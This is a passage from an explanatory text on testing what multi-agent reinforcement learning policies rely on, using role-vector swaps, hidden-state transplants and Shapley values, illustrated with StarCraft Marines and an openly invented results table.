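Researchers would first use one set of battles to decide which role vectors belong to the clump, measuring distances between the original vectors rather than on the plot. They would also define a retreat, for example as a move that takes a Marine further from its nearest enemy. In new battles, they would pair an attacking Marine with a retreating one at the same time step. They would then compute the attacker's probability of retreating with its own role vector, with another attacker's and with the retreating Marine's, keeping the attacker's observation and hidden state unchanged. ROMA draws its role vectors at random around a centre, so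 they should average each probability over many draws.

The table gives invented results for three policies.

| Role vector given to the attacker | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Another attacker's | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| A retreating Marine's | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Policy A uses something in the role vector that distinguishes the clump. Policy B does not use the role vector for this decision, however distinct the clump looks. Policy C retreats after receiving almost any other Marine's vector, so the swap probably just disrupts it. Without the second row, A and C would look the same. R3DM's training reward already compares an agent's behaviour under its teammates' role vectors, so the computation is practical.

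Even for Policy A, the swap transfers everything in the role vector, including any information about enemies or position. To isolate injury, researchers could run the retreating Marine's role encoder twice on the same moment, once with the Marine's health at 20% and once at 100%, and give the attacker each resulting vector. If the attacker's probability of retreating is 0.60 with the first vector and 0.58 with the second, the injury information has little effect on whether it retreats.

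The reverse swap tests whether the role vector explains the recorded retreats. Suppose the recorded battles contain 200 retreats, and giving each retreating Marine an attacker's role vector prevents 30 of them. By this test, the role vector accounts for only 15% of the retreats. The other 170 still happen after the swap, perhaps because the hidden state is enough to produce them.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a successful transplant of this general kind, though of hidden states rather than role vectors. Agents that started an episode in the normal way most often took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. With a hidden state copied from an agent that had already found it, they took about 50. The result was the same when the researchers randomised all the components except those that a correlation analysis had picked out.

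### Unnatural inputs

A swap can create a combination that never occurs in play. For example, an attacker's hidden state might encode full health while its new role vector encodes severe injury. Training may never have included such a pair, so the policy's response may reveal little about how it behaves in normal battles. Setting a message to zero has the same problem. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on a zeroed message even if the original messages contained nothing useful.

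Taking replacement values from real play reduces the risk, as in the orientation test with the cooks. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and replaces an agent's wrong estimates with correct ones, which partly makes up for the difference between simulation and the real world. In a swap, researchers can choose pairs of Marines in similar situations. They can also check whether the new combination of hidden state and role vector is further from its nearest recorded neighbour than recorded combinations usually are from theirs.

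An intervention may also produce the expected action for the wrong reason. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether a steering vector that works recreates a state the model naturally uses. Its test task has a hidden part that affects what should happen after later moves, so the correct continuation is known. One could check a transplanted hidden state similarly by following the Marine for several more steps. If the transplant only pushed the Marine towards moving back, its later actions might not resemble the donor's.

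### Redundant teammates and teammates who compensate

When two scouts report the same enemy, researchers need to remove their reports together as well as separately, but a unit with nine teammates has 36 pairs of them and 512 subsets. Shapley values divide the credit fairly among teammates. If either report alone is enough to trigger a retreat, each scout gets a value of one half, whereas removing the reports one at a time gives both scouts zero. For larger teams, researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which teammates are added, as Selmonaj and colleagues do.

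Teammates can also compensate for an intervention. Suppose a Marine that usually draws enemy fire stops after researchers alter its role vector. If another Marine takes over, the team may win just as often, and the first Marine's role vector will appear not to matter in a test based on reward. The test for lazy agents has this weakness too, since a productive cook will look lazy if its partner can do both jobs.

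The opposite error happened in the game Clean Up, where agents harvest fruit that grows only if someone cleans a nearby river. Interventions on Agent 1 lowered the rewards of both Agent 1 and Agent 2, which suggested that the two were coordinating. According to the thesis, however, Agent 1 relied on the pollution level and on the orientation of Agent 4, which did the cleaning. Without that information, Agent 1 got in Agent 2's way and collided with it, which lowered Agent 2's reward.

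Measuring action probabilities at the moment of the intervention avoids both errors, because nobody has had time to react. To measure later effects, researchers can replay the battle once with the teammates free to respond and once with their recorded actions fixed. If the team normally earns a reward of 20, and the intervention lowers it to 12 with fixed teammates but only to 19 with free ones, the teammates' responses recovered seven of the eight lost points. The fixed version works only for a few steps, because recorded actions soon stop making sense, for example when a Marine's recorded target is already dead.
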